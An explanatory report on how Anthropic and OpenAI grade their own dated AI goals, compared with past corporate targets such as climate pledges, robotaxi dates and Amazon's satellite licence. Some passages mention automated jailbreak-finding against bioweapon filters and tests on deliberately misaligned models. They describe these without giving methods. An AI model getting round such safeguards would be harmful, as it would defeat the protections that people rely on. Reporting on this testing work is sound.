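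## What happens when a developer sets dated goals and grades itself?

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, arguing that a pause by one company might not make the world safer, and published a list of dated safety goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. OpenAI already had a dated target, an "automated research intern" by September 2026. Both companies have since announced results, and each decided for itself whether it had succeeded.

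### How Anthropic's roadmap works

Anthropic gives each goal on its roadmap a target date and a description. For most goals, it has also stated its confidence, in phrases such as "moderate confidence" or "highly confident". A log on the same page lists every change and result. When Anthropic completes a goal or changes it substantially, it moves the old wording to its *Previous goals* archive, so anyone can compare the February version with the October one.

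On 29 July, Anthropic changed a deadline on the page from 15 September to 30 September. The log and the archive show that the company had set 30 September in May and that 15 September was a typing error. Without these records, readers could mistake the change for a quiet two-week delay.

Anthropic describes the roadmap as a "forcing function", meaning that public dates should push its departments to cooperate. The company reserves the right to change the goals but says it will try not to weaken one just because it can't meet it. The public version leaves out some details, which full-time staff, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can read.

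### The results so far

The table shows where the goals stood after Anthropic's update of 19 October 2026.

| Goal | Original date | Changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | None | Finished on 29 March; Anthropic set no follow-up goal |
| Choose and start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | None | Declared complete on 2 April |
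| Plan a high-security research environment | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved" |
| Build a prototype that proves which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | "Provable" became "verification" | "Broadly achieved" in full |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | None | Declared complete on 8 July |
| Keep Claude in line with its constitution | 1 October 2026 | One deadline loosened in July | Retired on 19 October, with some parts done less fully than planned |
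| Beat outside testers at finding ways past safeguards | 1 January 2027 | None | Completed on 6 October |
| Investigate attacks automatically | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
| Keep central records of critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
| Improve security across the company | 1 July 2027 | Widened in October | Open |
| Propose how governments can support embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Added in October | Open |
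| Propose ways to control the pace of AI | 15 January 2027 | Added in October | Open |

Anthropic counts six of the seven goals with a result as completed or fulfilled, one as retired, and none as missed. Judged strictly by their original wording and dates, only the data report and the testing goal would clearly pass. The secure environment would fail because it was four and a half months late, and the constitution goal would fail because it fell short. The other three are arguable because Anthropic reworded one and declared the other two complete after their due dates, one by a day and the other by a week, without saying when it had finished them.

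The testing goal shows how good self-grading can be. In February, Anthropic said it would develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards. The method had to match everyone who took part in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. The company said it would judge this by comparing the two sets of findings in a report. It then gave its automated system the same eight questions as the outsiders and ran it against three generations of its bioweapon filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 contests and tied the other, and it took a day or two, compared with weeks or months for the bounties.

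There is still room for doubt because the February wording concerned what all the participants could do together. A hundred people might collectively find many different weaknesses even if none of them beat the system on any single question. Anthropic judged that its system's findings were more substantial overall, but it didn't explain in its announcement how it had scored them, and said a longer account would follow.

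It is hard to tell what Anthropic had promised for the secure research environment. Ten days before the May deadline, the company moved the date to put the resources into more urgent security work. In October it reported that it had built a prototype and listed the controls the environment would need, but had not focused on a matching level of physical security. The deadline covered only the list and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines, while the description of the whole project included physical security. A judge could therefore conclude either that Anthropic had done more than it promised or that it had done less.

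Anthropic's constitution is a public document that sets out how the company wants Claude to behave. The company kept it up to date and used interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, in its safety assessments. But it tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data and labeled that goal "retired", because the first check had found nothing that existing reviews missed. That is a sensible reason to stop, but readers can't tell from the label whether Anthropic thinks it met the goal. In February the company had "high confidence" that it could do the parts of its safety assessments that didn't involve interpretability, and those parts seem to include the testing that fell short.

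Anthropic had already loosened one part of this goal in July, in a change it called a clarification. Originally, the company had 90 days to update the public constitution after a relevant internal change. Under the new version, the 90 days start when Anthropic deploys a model trained on the changed text. If the company revised the text in January and deployed such a model in June, the deadline would move from April to September.

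The goal due on 15 December 2026 was still open on 24 November. It calls for a policy proposal on embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. In November, Amodei made such evaluators one of five elements of his outline for legislation, so Anthropic may build on that outline or count it as meeting the goal. Readers will be able to check whether whatever Anthropic publishes covers the topics listed in the goal: how evaluators are funded, what access they need and how to protect their independence. The January goal is much harder to miss, because Anthropic can meet it by publishing a proposal or by explaining why it decided not to.

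### OpenAI's research intern

In an October 2025 livestream, Sam Altman said "we think it is plausible" that OpenAI would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. His wording was a forecast, but OpenAI has since treated it as a goal. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had succeeded "according to our measurements".

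The description of the intern changed between October 2025 and March 2026. The October wording below comes partly from The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, which reported what OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in the same presentation. The March wording comes from Heaven (2026), *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*.

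| Date | What the intern would do |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Work at the level of an intern and significantly speed up human research |
| March 2026 | Handle tasks that would take a person a few days |
| September 2026 | Carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days |

The length of the tasks in OpenAI's definition was public almost six months before the announcement, so OpenAI did not invent the definition at the last minute. But the final version adds that the tasks are well defined and that a person directs the work, and it no longer requires research to speed up. OpenAI says many of its staff think agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but this is an impression and not part of the test.

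The definition also doesn't require any particular success rate, so an agent that finished one three-day task and failed the next 99 would meet it. OpenAI was therefore probably right to say it had met its definition, but we learn little from that about how useful the intern is.

Fortune (2026) called the announcement an "unusually granular picture" of automation inside a leading AI company. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Jungco (2026) warned in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that this figure measures how long the agents ran, not what they achieved, so it shouldn't be read as three extra researchers for each human one. Experiments per researcher reached their highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though researchers also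 had more computing power. Attendance at help sessions for colleagues fell in several teams, and one team then stopped holding them.

Success rates are more relevant, and OpenAI reported that they generally rose between January and July. But the longest tasks it discusses in the text would take a person four to eight hours, whereas the definition refers to tasks of a few days. In more than half of the successful tasks of that four-to-eight-hour length, a person had to step in at least once.

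OpenAI published a second report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finished tasks without human help.

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23 percent | 46 percent |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13 percent | 35 percent |

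That is fast progress in seven months. It also suggests that the definition depends heavily on the words "under human direction". If a three-day task were three one-day tasks in a row, each with a 35 percent chance of success, an agent working alone would finish it about 4 percent of the time. Real tasks don't divide so neatly, and agents can sometimes recover from a mistake, so this is only a rough guide.

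OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, and such a change could greatly affect the overall success rate. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded alone at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. If researchers gave agents equal numbers of each, the overall rate would be 52 percent. If they noticed the difference and gave agents three monitoring tasks for every coding task, the rate would rise to about 66 percent without any improvement in the agents.

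### The automated researcher of 2028

OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In October 2025, Altman said the company wanted to build one "and define what that means", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. OpenAI has not yet settled on a definition. The Decoder reported that Pachocki described a fully autonomous system that could run its own research projects. By September 2026, OpenAI was describing a researcher that "can work under human supervision". The two descriptions are compatible, since a doctoral student has a supervisor and still runs a project, but a system could meet the newer one and fall well short of the older one.

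Watching whether better models arrive faster than before probably wouldn't settle whether OpenAI's claim is true, although Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) suggested ignoring the definitions and said this test "would settle it". The evaluation group METR tried to measure this kind of speed-up at Anthropic, with far more data than the public has. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks on the study, reviewed internal test results, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current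 acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders who could see only release dates would be much less certain than METR.

A fair test would examine the AI researcher's work directly. An outside panel could write 30 research questions in 2027, each about three months' work for a skilled person, and keep them secret until the test. For every question, the AI and a human researcher would get the same written briefing and the same computing power, with no help afterwards. Reviewers would choose the better piece of work without knowing which was the AI's. Some questions should concern alignment, because OpenAI says its AI researcher will advance that too.

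The panel would also have to set a pass mark, such as winning at least 12 of the 30 comparisons. An AI as good as the human researchers would win half the time on average and have a 90 percent chance of passing. One that won only 30 percent of comparisons on average would have a 16 percent chance. Three months of 30 researchers' time is expensive, but OpenAI's median researcher was already using $2,400 of AI a day by October. The panel could also publish results for shorter questions first, to show how far the AI had got before March 2028.

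### What self-grading can and can't show

A company can report things about itself that outsiders could not find out. Anthropic disclosed that it had tested its safety arguments less than planned, and OpenAI disclosed that its agents often needed help. Such admissions are fairly credible because the company gains little by making them up. Favourable grades deserve more suspicion, and the two cases show three ways they can mislead.

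OpenAI settled the details of its definition late, so it could choose them after learning what its agents could do. Anthropic's archive marks a goal as "Completed" that the company had only "broadly achieved". Anthropic also withdrew the goal it had met only in part. A company that set ten goals, met six and withdrew the other four could truthfully announce that it had completed every goal it kept.

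A company can also round down when it would rather not have crossed a threshold. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up of its research below twofold, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it still considered a speed-up of more than 2 plausible. The public statement was defensible, but "roughly 2" would have told readers more. They know about the difference only because METR read both versions.

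There is little evidence yet that the roadmap forces Anthropic to do anything. The company met the testing goal early, but might have done so without a public date. When work on the secure environment competed with other work, Anthropic moved the deadline, which may have been the right decision. In May it decided not to set a dated goal for its new data-retention project, because it thought internal processes would be enough to keep the work moving.

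### Cheap repairs

The most useful repair is to fix the test before the work starts. In October 2025, OpenAI could have written:

> By 30 September 2026, our agents will complete at least 60 of 100 research tasks with one written briefing and no further help. Each task would take a skilled researcher two to three days.

It would also have needed to say who would choose the tasks and keep them secret. The number 60 is arbitrary, and OpenAI might have preferred 40 or allowed two interventions per task. Any of these would have been better than no number, because readers would have known in advance what success meant.

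Naming an outside judge costs more, but both companies could use people who already do similar work. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It says evaluators should be experts who hold no shares in the company they evaluate. A month earlier, it had announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says evaluators embedded in a company can "verify that it is keeping its safety commitments". They could also grade the roadmap. Confirming that an internal report exists might take an afternoon, whereas METR needed 11 weeks to measure research speed.

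Using an outside judge leaves some problems unsolved. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has set standards for what embedded evaluators may see, how they should report or who should pay them. Anthropic could also redact METR's reports, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and say whether important findings depended on the redacted material. Any judge of a developer's goals should ask for the same right.

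Two more repairs would take almost no effort. Developers could add "partly met" and "missed" to their list of results, and count a goal as missed if they withdraw it in the six months before its date. They could also replace "moderate confidence" with a probability. If Anthropic had given the constitution goal an 85 percent chance and a judge had marked it as missed, its Brier score would have been a poor 0.72. After 20 or 30 such scores, people would have some idea how far to trust the company's stated probabilities.

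### A benefit goal on the roadmap

Anthropic's roadmap has no goals to cure a disease or cut emissions, but its format would suit such goals. OpenAI came close to setting one in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), which forecast that AI would make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. The forecast has dates, but a judge would have to guess which discoveries count as "very small" and which as "more significant".

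A developer could replace it with a goal about Alzheimer's disease. Its AI would propose 20 proteins as targets for new drugs, and a panel of specialists would propose 20 of their own. An independent laboratory would then test all 40 in human nerve cells without knowing who had proposed which. With the repairs, the roadmap entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Find new drug targets for Alzheimer's disease |
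| Target date | 31 December 2028 |
| Set on | 1 February 2027 |
| Test | At least 6 of the AI's 20 proteins pass the laboratory's test, and at least twice as many as the specialists' |
| Confidence | 40 percent |
| Judge | A university laboratory with no financial tie to the developer, which publishes all 40 results |
| Possible results | Met, partly met (at least 6 pass, but fewer than twice the specialists' number), missed |
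| Withdrawal | Counts as missed after 30 June 2028 |
| Log | 12 May 2028: target date moved to 31 March 2029 because the cells grew more slowly than expected. The judge will report the result against both dates. |
| Archive | Wording of 1 February 2027, with the original date |

If 15 percent of proposals normally pass and the AI is no better than the specialists, the developer has less than a 7 percent chance of meeting this goal. Success would therefore be good evidence that the AI can find targets people miss. The developer would still be far from having a treatment, and could add the first human trial as the next entry.

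## Have verifiable targets constrained technology firms before?

Anthropic published its roadmap only in February 2026, so there has been little time to see what the company does when a public target becomes hard to meet. Technology firms have older targets with clearer results. Some were voluntary, such as Google's and Microsoft's climate goals, Elon Musk's dates for self-driving cars, and OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety research. Others had money or legal rights attached. Amazon stood to lose most of its satellite licence if it launched satellites too slowly, the electronics manufacturer Foxconn could earn tax credits in Wisconsin by hiring people, and Musk could earn billions of dollars in Tesla shares if the company grew.

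### Google's and Microsoft's climate goals

Google wants to run on carbon-free electricity every hour in every region where it operates by 2030, according to ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions*. It also wants to reach net-zero emissions by then, partly by halving its emissions from their 2019 level. Microsoft promised in 2020 to become "carbon negative" by 2030, which its *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) describes as cutting emissions and removing more carbon than the company emits.

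Both companies have since built AI data centres rapidly. The Google figures below come from ESG Dive, and the Microsoft figures come from The Next Web's *Microsoft promised to be carbon negative. Its emissions just jumped 25%*.

| | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Latest year reported | Calendar 2025 | Fiscal 2025, which ended in June 2025 |
| Change in emissions over that year | Up 18 percent | Up 25 percent, to 20.3 million tonnes |
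| Change since the baseline year | Up 81 percent since 2019 | Up about 58 percent since 2020 |

To halve its 2019 emissions by 2030, Google would have to cut its 2025 emissions by 72 percent, or about 23 percent a year. But its emissions have just had their largest annual rise since it began reporting them, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). If Microsoft's emissions stayed level, it would have to remove more than 20 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2030. In addition to its earlier contracts, the 29 removal projects it added in 2025 should supply about 45 million tonnes over three decades, or roughly 1.5 million a year.

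Neither company has missed its goal yet, and nobody can fine them if they do. Both calculate their own emissions, though the accounting firm Deloitte reviewed some of Microsoft's figures. Google also decides which of its suppliers' emissions count towards its goal, and it leaves out certain purchases that it considers peripheral to its business or hard to influence.

Google has also softened its language. Roytburg (2024) quotes its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying "We have committed to be 24-7 carbon free". In June 2026 its sustainability chief called both goals "intentionally aspirational", said Google had been clear about this from the start, and admitted they were "getting harder" to reach (Brandt, 2026, *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*). Notebookcheck reports that Google had taken the net-zero goal off its main sustainability page a year earlier, leaving it in the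 appendix of a report.

The goals still seem to have changed what the companies buy. A company can match its yearly electricity use by buying enough solar power at midday, even if its data centres run on gas at night. Google has matched its yearly use with renewable purchases for nine years, but only about 65 percent of its electricity is carbon-free under the stricter standard, which matches use and supply hour by hour. The hourly standard gives Google a reason to buy power that is available at night. S&P Global (2026) describes one such deal, for 500 megawatts from small nuclear reactors in Tennessee, due between 2030 and 2035. In 2025 Google signed contracts for more than 12 gigawatts of new clean energy, and its carbon-free share held almost steady while its electricity use grew by 37 percent.

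Microsoft's reported emissions rose partly because it paused its purchases of certificates that let a company claim renewable electricity from existing plants. S&P Global notes that critics have long called the practice greenwashing, because the certificates may not add any clean power to the grid. Microsoft is moving to long-term contracts for new plants instead, according to OPB's *Microsoft’s climate-warming emissions surge 25%, driven by AI* (2026). The change raised purchased electricity from nearly 2 percent of its reported emissions to 13 percent, which accounts for more than half of the year's rise. Someone who looked only at the total would have judged Microsoft more harshly for a decision that probably helps the climate.

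Nobody knows how much of this the companies would have done without the goals. Google estimates that its 2025 footprint would have been five times as large without its efficiency measures and clean energy. But efficient chips also save money, so Google would have wanted many of them anyway.

The companies' annual reports are a clearer achievement. Microsoft has started publishing its data centres' electricity and water use by metropolitan area. Google reported that it had missed two smaller goals for 2025. Recycled material made up 48 percent of the plastic in its products, against a target of 50 percent, and the company kept 84 percent of its food waste out of landfill, against a target of 100 percent.

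### Musk's robotaxis

Musk has given dates for self-driving Teslas since at least 2016.

| When he spoke | What he predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla made no such drive in 2017 |
| April 2019 | "Over a million robotaxis on the road" in 2020 | Tesla ran no robotaxi service in 2020 |
| July 2025 | Rides for about half of the American population by the end of 2025, if regulators agreed | Tesla offered rides in two areas, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area |

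Musk's 2019 prediction included a number and a year, but he was counting ordinary Teslas that a software update would later turn into taxis. Tesla built its millionth car in March 2020, so a supporter could say that the million vehicles were on the road and only the software was late. Supporters could not have made that argument if the target had been "one million paid trips with nobody in the driver's seat by 31 December 2020".

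Tesla launched a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat of each car. In January 2026 it began offering some rides without the employee. Musk's prediction that Tesla would carry passengers in self-driving cars came true at least five years late.

Missing the dates did Tesla little harm. Its shares rose more than 700 percent in 2020, largely for other reasons, even though the million robotaxis due that year did not appear. It also kept selling a package called Full Self-Driving, at a price that peaked at $15,000, to customers who still had to watch the road. In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles found that Tesla had marketed its driver-assistance features deceptively, and gave the company time to correct this. But that case concerned the features' names and descriptions, not the missed dates.

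### OpenAI's 20 percent

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out within four years how to control AI far more intelligent than people. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort. This was an input commitment, and keeping it was almost entirely within OpenAI's control.

Less than a year later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received that much, according to people familiar with its work. According to Quartz's summary of the reports, OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team, ten months into the four years.

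The promise was vaguer than it sounded. One person told Kahn that OpenAI had never settled whether the promise meant 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent a year. The words "secured to date" also limited it to a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, though many people took it to mean a fifth of everything OpenAI had. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by that date and had 1,000 by 2027, the promised 20 units would be only 2 percent of the 2027 total.

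In August 2024 Sam Altman restated the promise on X, writing that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources "to safety efforts across the entire company". That is much broader than research on controlling superhuman AI, and could include the filters OpenAI needs to sell ChatGPT. The original four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still claim to have kept its word, but neither version of the promise named anyone who would check.

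The consequences for OpenAI were bad publicity and the loss of at least one senior researcher who was unhappy about computing power. Outsiders know about the shortfall mainly because employees talked to a journalist.

### Amazon's satellites

Amazon's target came from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the regulator that licenses satellites in the United States. The FCC sets deadlines so that companies can't claim radio frequencies and leave them unused. In July 2020 it allowed Amazon to build a network of 3,236 internet satellites, a number it later reduced to 3,232. Amazon had to have half of them, 1,616, working in orbit by 30 July 2026, and the rest by 30 July 2029.

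The rules set two penalties for missing the first date. The company would lose the right to launch any satellite that wasn't yet in orbit, and it would forfeit a bond. By the formula in eCFR's *Surety bonds*, part of an online edition of American federal regulations, the bond is

$1,000,000 + $4,000,000 × D / 2,192

where D is the number of days since the licence, up to a limit of 2,192. After six years this comes to $5 million. Amazon had invested more than $10 billion, so the bond was worth at most 0.05 percent of what the company had already spent. The threat to the licence mattered far more.

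Amazon asked for a two-year extension in January 2026, when it had launched 180 satellites. It blamed a shortage of rockets, along with bad weather and technical problems, and said it had paid millions of dollars above the contract price to speed up launches. It expected to have about 700 in orbit by the deadline. *Success for Amazon LEO launch* (Forrester, 2026) put the total at 396 on 2 July, about a quarter of the number required.

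By then the FCC had waived the larger penalty. Its order of 5 June, *Application for Extension or Waiver of the Milestone Deadline* (2026), let Amazon keep launching after the missed deadline. SpaceX, then the only company selling broadband to American consumers from low orbit, had argued that the unlaunched satellites should go to the back of the queue for frequencies. The FCC replied that consumers needed a second provider and that shrinking Amazon's network would reduce their choice.

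The FCC still refused to waive Amazon's bond, and it ruled that satellites launched after the deadline would temporarily lose their priority over systems licensed later. Priority matters when two networks need the same frequencies. The satellites regain it on 30 March 2028, or earlier if Amazon reaches 1,616 satellites. Amazon can bring the date forward to 30 October 2027 by certifying that it has built enough satellites and booked enough rockets to reach that number. The 2029 deadline and its original penalty still stand.

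Launches then slowed. *Amazon Navigates Launch Delays with Under 400 Satellites in Orbit* (SatNews, 2026) reported in early November that the total was still below 400. A launch on 24 November took it just above that number (Jewett, 2026, *Arianespace Mission Takes Amazon Leo to More than 400 Satellites*). To meet the 2029 deadline, Amazon must now launch about 88 satellites a month. On 3 December, Amazon (2026) announced a contract for 120 more launches, but these begin in 2029 and will carry later generations of satellite. For the first generation, Amazon depends mostly on launches it had already booked.

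### Foxconn in Wisconsin

Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles most iPhones, signed a contract with Wisconsin in November 2017. It planned to invest $10 billion in a factory for large display screens and employ up to 13,000 people. In return, the state offered up to $2.85 billion in tax credits, which it would pay only as Foxconn hired workers and built the factory. A state agency would check the payroll each year.

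Foxconn had to employ at least 260 people by the end of 2018 to earn any credits for jobs that year, but it reported 178. The minimum for 2019 was 520. Foxconn said it had passed that, but the agency counted only 281 employees who qualified. The Verge reported in October 2020 that Foxconn had rushed to hire people before the end-of-year count, and that many had little to do. The agency refused to pay for either year. It also pointed out that Foxconn wasn't building the factory described in the contract.

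In April 2021 the state and Foxconn signed a much smaller deal. Foxconn would create 1,454 jobs and invest $672 million in return for up to $80 million in credits. The job target fell by 89 percent, and the most the state could pay per job fell from about $219,000 to $55,000. Foxconn earned credits under the new terms. In November 2025 the state and the company agreed to amend the contract again to cover a planned $569 million expansion.

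The conditions did not get Wisconsin its 13,000 jobs, but they saved the state from paying for them. Local governments, however, had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on land, roads and water pipes before anyone knew how many people Foxconn would hire. Foxconn had guaranteed some property-tax payments, which reduced the risk, but local governments could not withhold money they had already spent. Microsoft later bought some of the land for data centres.

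### Tesla's pay awards

In 2018 Tesla's shareholders approved a pay plan for Musk that contained no guaranteed salary or bonus but offered him share options in 12 portions. To earn the first, he had to raise Tesla's stock-market value from less than $60 billion to $100 billion and meet a target for revenue or profit. Each further portion required him to add another $50 billion in value and meet another revenue or profit target. Tesla's average value had to reach the required level over both six months and 30 days, so that a brief jump in the share price wouldn't count.

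Tesla had met the targets for all 12 portions by early 2023, about five years before the plan expired. Most of the evidence came from share prices and audited accounts, so there was little to dispute. This is the clearest success among the six cases.

It is harder to tell how much the award contributed. Musk already owned about 22 percent of Tesla, so every extra $50 billion of market value made him roughly $11 billion richer even without the award. Kathaleen McCormick, the Delaware judge who heard a shareholder's challenge to the plan, made this point when she struck it down in January 2024. She also found that Musk had too much influence over the directors who negotiated it, and that shareholders had not been told enough. Tesla had projected that it would soon reach some of the early targets.

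The legal fight shows how a company can protect a reward when the original terms are in doubt. Shareholders voted for the 2018 plan again in June 2024. In August 2025 the board granted Musk 96 million shares, then worth about $29 billion, mainly on condition that he stayed in a senior job for two years. He would give up these shares if the courts restored the 2018 plan, which Delaware's Supreme Court did that December.

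In November 2025, Tesla shareholders approved a new ten-year pay plan that could give Musk about another 12 percent of the company. One of its targets is a million robotaxis in commercial operation, the same number he had predicted for 2020. The new target is much better defined, because Tesla must average that number over three months. But the plan also lets the board treat a target of this kind as met if events outside Tesla's control, such as a war or a change in the law, interfere with meeting it.

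### Do penalties make targets work?

| Case | Outside measurement | Automatic consequence | Firm's control over the result | Renegotiation | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's and Microsoft's climate goals | Partial; the firms calculate their own emissions | None | Moderate; they depend on grids and suppliers | Easy; the firm can reword its goal | Emissions far above baseline; goals due in 2030 |
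| Musk's robotaxi dates | No named judge, but anyone could see the result | None | Moderate; the technology was unproven | Easy; Musk gave a new date | Missed repeatedly |
| OpenAI's computing power | None | None | Almost complete | Easy; Altman restated it in a post | Reportedly far short when the team closed |
| Amazon's satellites | Yes, by the FCC | Yes, but the FCC waived the larger penalty | Moderate; Amazon relies on rocket companies | Hard; a public application that took four months | About a quarter of the target |
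| Foxconn's jobs | Yes, by a state agency | Yes; no credits without jobs | High over hiring, lower over demand for screens | Moderate; the state had to agree | Original target missed, then cut by 89 percent |
| Tesla's 2018 award | Yes, by the stock market and auditors | Yes; no options without growth | Moderate | Hard; needed shareholders, and ended up in court | All 12 portions earned |

High stakes don't guarantee that a company will meet its target. Tesla's award, the robotaxi dates and OpenAI's promise all fit the idea that targets work when a company stands to lose a lot by missing them, but two other cases don't. Amazon faced the loss of 88 percent of its network and still missed its deadline by a wide margin, because the rockets it needed didn't exist. Foxconn passed up a potential $2.85 billion because it no longer thought the factory was worth building.

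Penalties also have to be believable. Enforcing the FCC's harshest rule would have hurt the consumers the agency was trying to help, so Amazon could reasonably guess that the FCC wouldn't enforce it. Wisconsin could enforce its contract more easily, because it only had to keep its money. A government or customer that wants a company's project to succeed will probably find it easier to withhold a payment than to take away a licence, and easier to enforce a modest penalty than a ruinous one. The FCC has proposed rules that move in this direction. They would replace the current bond for networks like Amazon's with a $10 million bond that shrinks as the company launches its satellites, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

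Even so, companies needed outside approval to change the formal deadlines. To change its target, Amazon had to file an application stating how many satellites it had, how many it expected and why it was late. A competitor could object, and the FCC had to publish its reasons. Foxconn had to persuade a state agency. OpenAI, by contrast, could shut its team and redefine its voluntary promise without asking anyone. Outside control over the terms may therefore matter as much as the size of the penalty, at least in letting the public see what happened.

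OpenAI's case also weakens the idea that companies will keep promises about things they control. Money and computing power always have other uses. OpenAI could have met its promise by taking chips away from its products, but its leaders apparently preferred not to.

The climate goals are the best counterevidence. No law or contract required Google to aim for carbon-free power every hour, yet it buys electricity differently from a company that only wants its clean energy purchases to match its electricity use over a year. Both firms publish embarrassing figures, partly because they have reported every year for a long time and skipping a year would attract attention.

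Six cases cannot settle the question, particularly as all of them are famous and failures attract more attention than targets quietly met. The link between penalties or rewards and success is far from perfect in these cases, and even a perfect link would prove little. If three of the six targets had been met purely by chance, there would still be a 1 in 20 probability that they were the three with penalties or rewards.

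### What happens across many companies

The largest body of evidence concerns climate targets, because so many companies have set them. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies whose targets for cutting emissions ended in 2020.

| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 61 percent |
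| Reported missing it | 88 | 8 percent |
| Stopped reporting on it | 320 | 31 percent |

Among the companies that reported a result, 88 percent had met their target. If every company that did not report a result had failed, the true rate would be 61 percent. Some of those companies may have merged or replaced the target with a harder one, so the true rate is probably between these two figures. Missing results were more than three times as common as reported failures.

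A success rate of at least 61 percent is better than the six cases suggest. But companies choose their own climate targets and can choose easy ones, and the pandemic cut many companies' emissions in the year these targets fell due. The study therefore shows that companies often meet the targets they set, but it doesn't show that the targets caused the cuts.

Some outside bodies act when a company fails to follow up on a promise. The Science Based Targets initiative, a non-profit that checks whether corporate climate targets are ambitious enough, gives companies two years to submit a detailed target after they promise one. In March 2024 it publicly marked the net-zero commitments of more than 200 companies as removed because the companies had missed that deadline. Microsoft was among them, though it kept its own 2030 goal. The rule is easy to apply because the initiative only has to check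 whether a document has arrived.

Evidence on rewards is less encouraging than Tesla's experience. *Pay for Environmental Performance* (Eccles, Ioannou and colleagues, 2012) compared companies that paid staff to reduce carbon emissions with companies that didn't. Those offering money tended to have higher emissions, while those offering recognition or other non-financial rewards tended to have lower ones. Companies with a growing emissions problem may be more likely to introduce bonuses, so the money may not have caused the difference. The link between bonuses and higher emissions also disappeared when the bonuses went to people formally responsible for environmental performance.

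The counterfactual problem also applies to subsidies like Foxconn's. In *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*, the economist Timothy Bartik (2018) reviewed 30 studies and estimated that a typical incentive changes between 2 and 25 percent of companies' decisions about where to locate or expand. By that estimate, at least three in four companies that meet a subsidised jobs target would have made a similar decision without the subsidy.

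Jiang and colleagues also examined what happened to companies after the 88 admitted failures. They found no noticeable change in share prices, no fall in environmental ratings, and no increase in environmental proposals from shareholders. The press barely covered the misses. Announcing the same kinds of targets had earlier brought companies more favourable coverage and better environmental ratings.

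## What could give a missed milestone a consequence?

The companies that admitted missing their 2020 climate targets got little bad press, and their share prices did not noticeably fall. An AI developer that missed a benefit milestone would probably face equally mild consequences, unless somebody had the power to sue it, fine it or withhold money from it. Shareholders, regulators and funders already have some of that power, but it rarely applies when a developer fails to deliver a promised cure.

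### The duty to report on public benefit

Anthropic and the company through which OpenAI does business are both Delaware public benefit corporations. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires such a company to name at least one "specific" public benefit in its charter. At least every two years, the company must also send its stockholders a statement containing its objectives for promoting the benefit, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of its success.

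That is close to a legal duty to set milestones. But the directors choose the objectives and standards, and the law doesn't require a number or a date. The company needn't publish the statement or let an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require this. Directors whose objective was "to support medical research" could truthfully report success every time.

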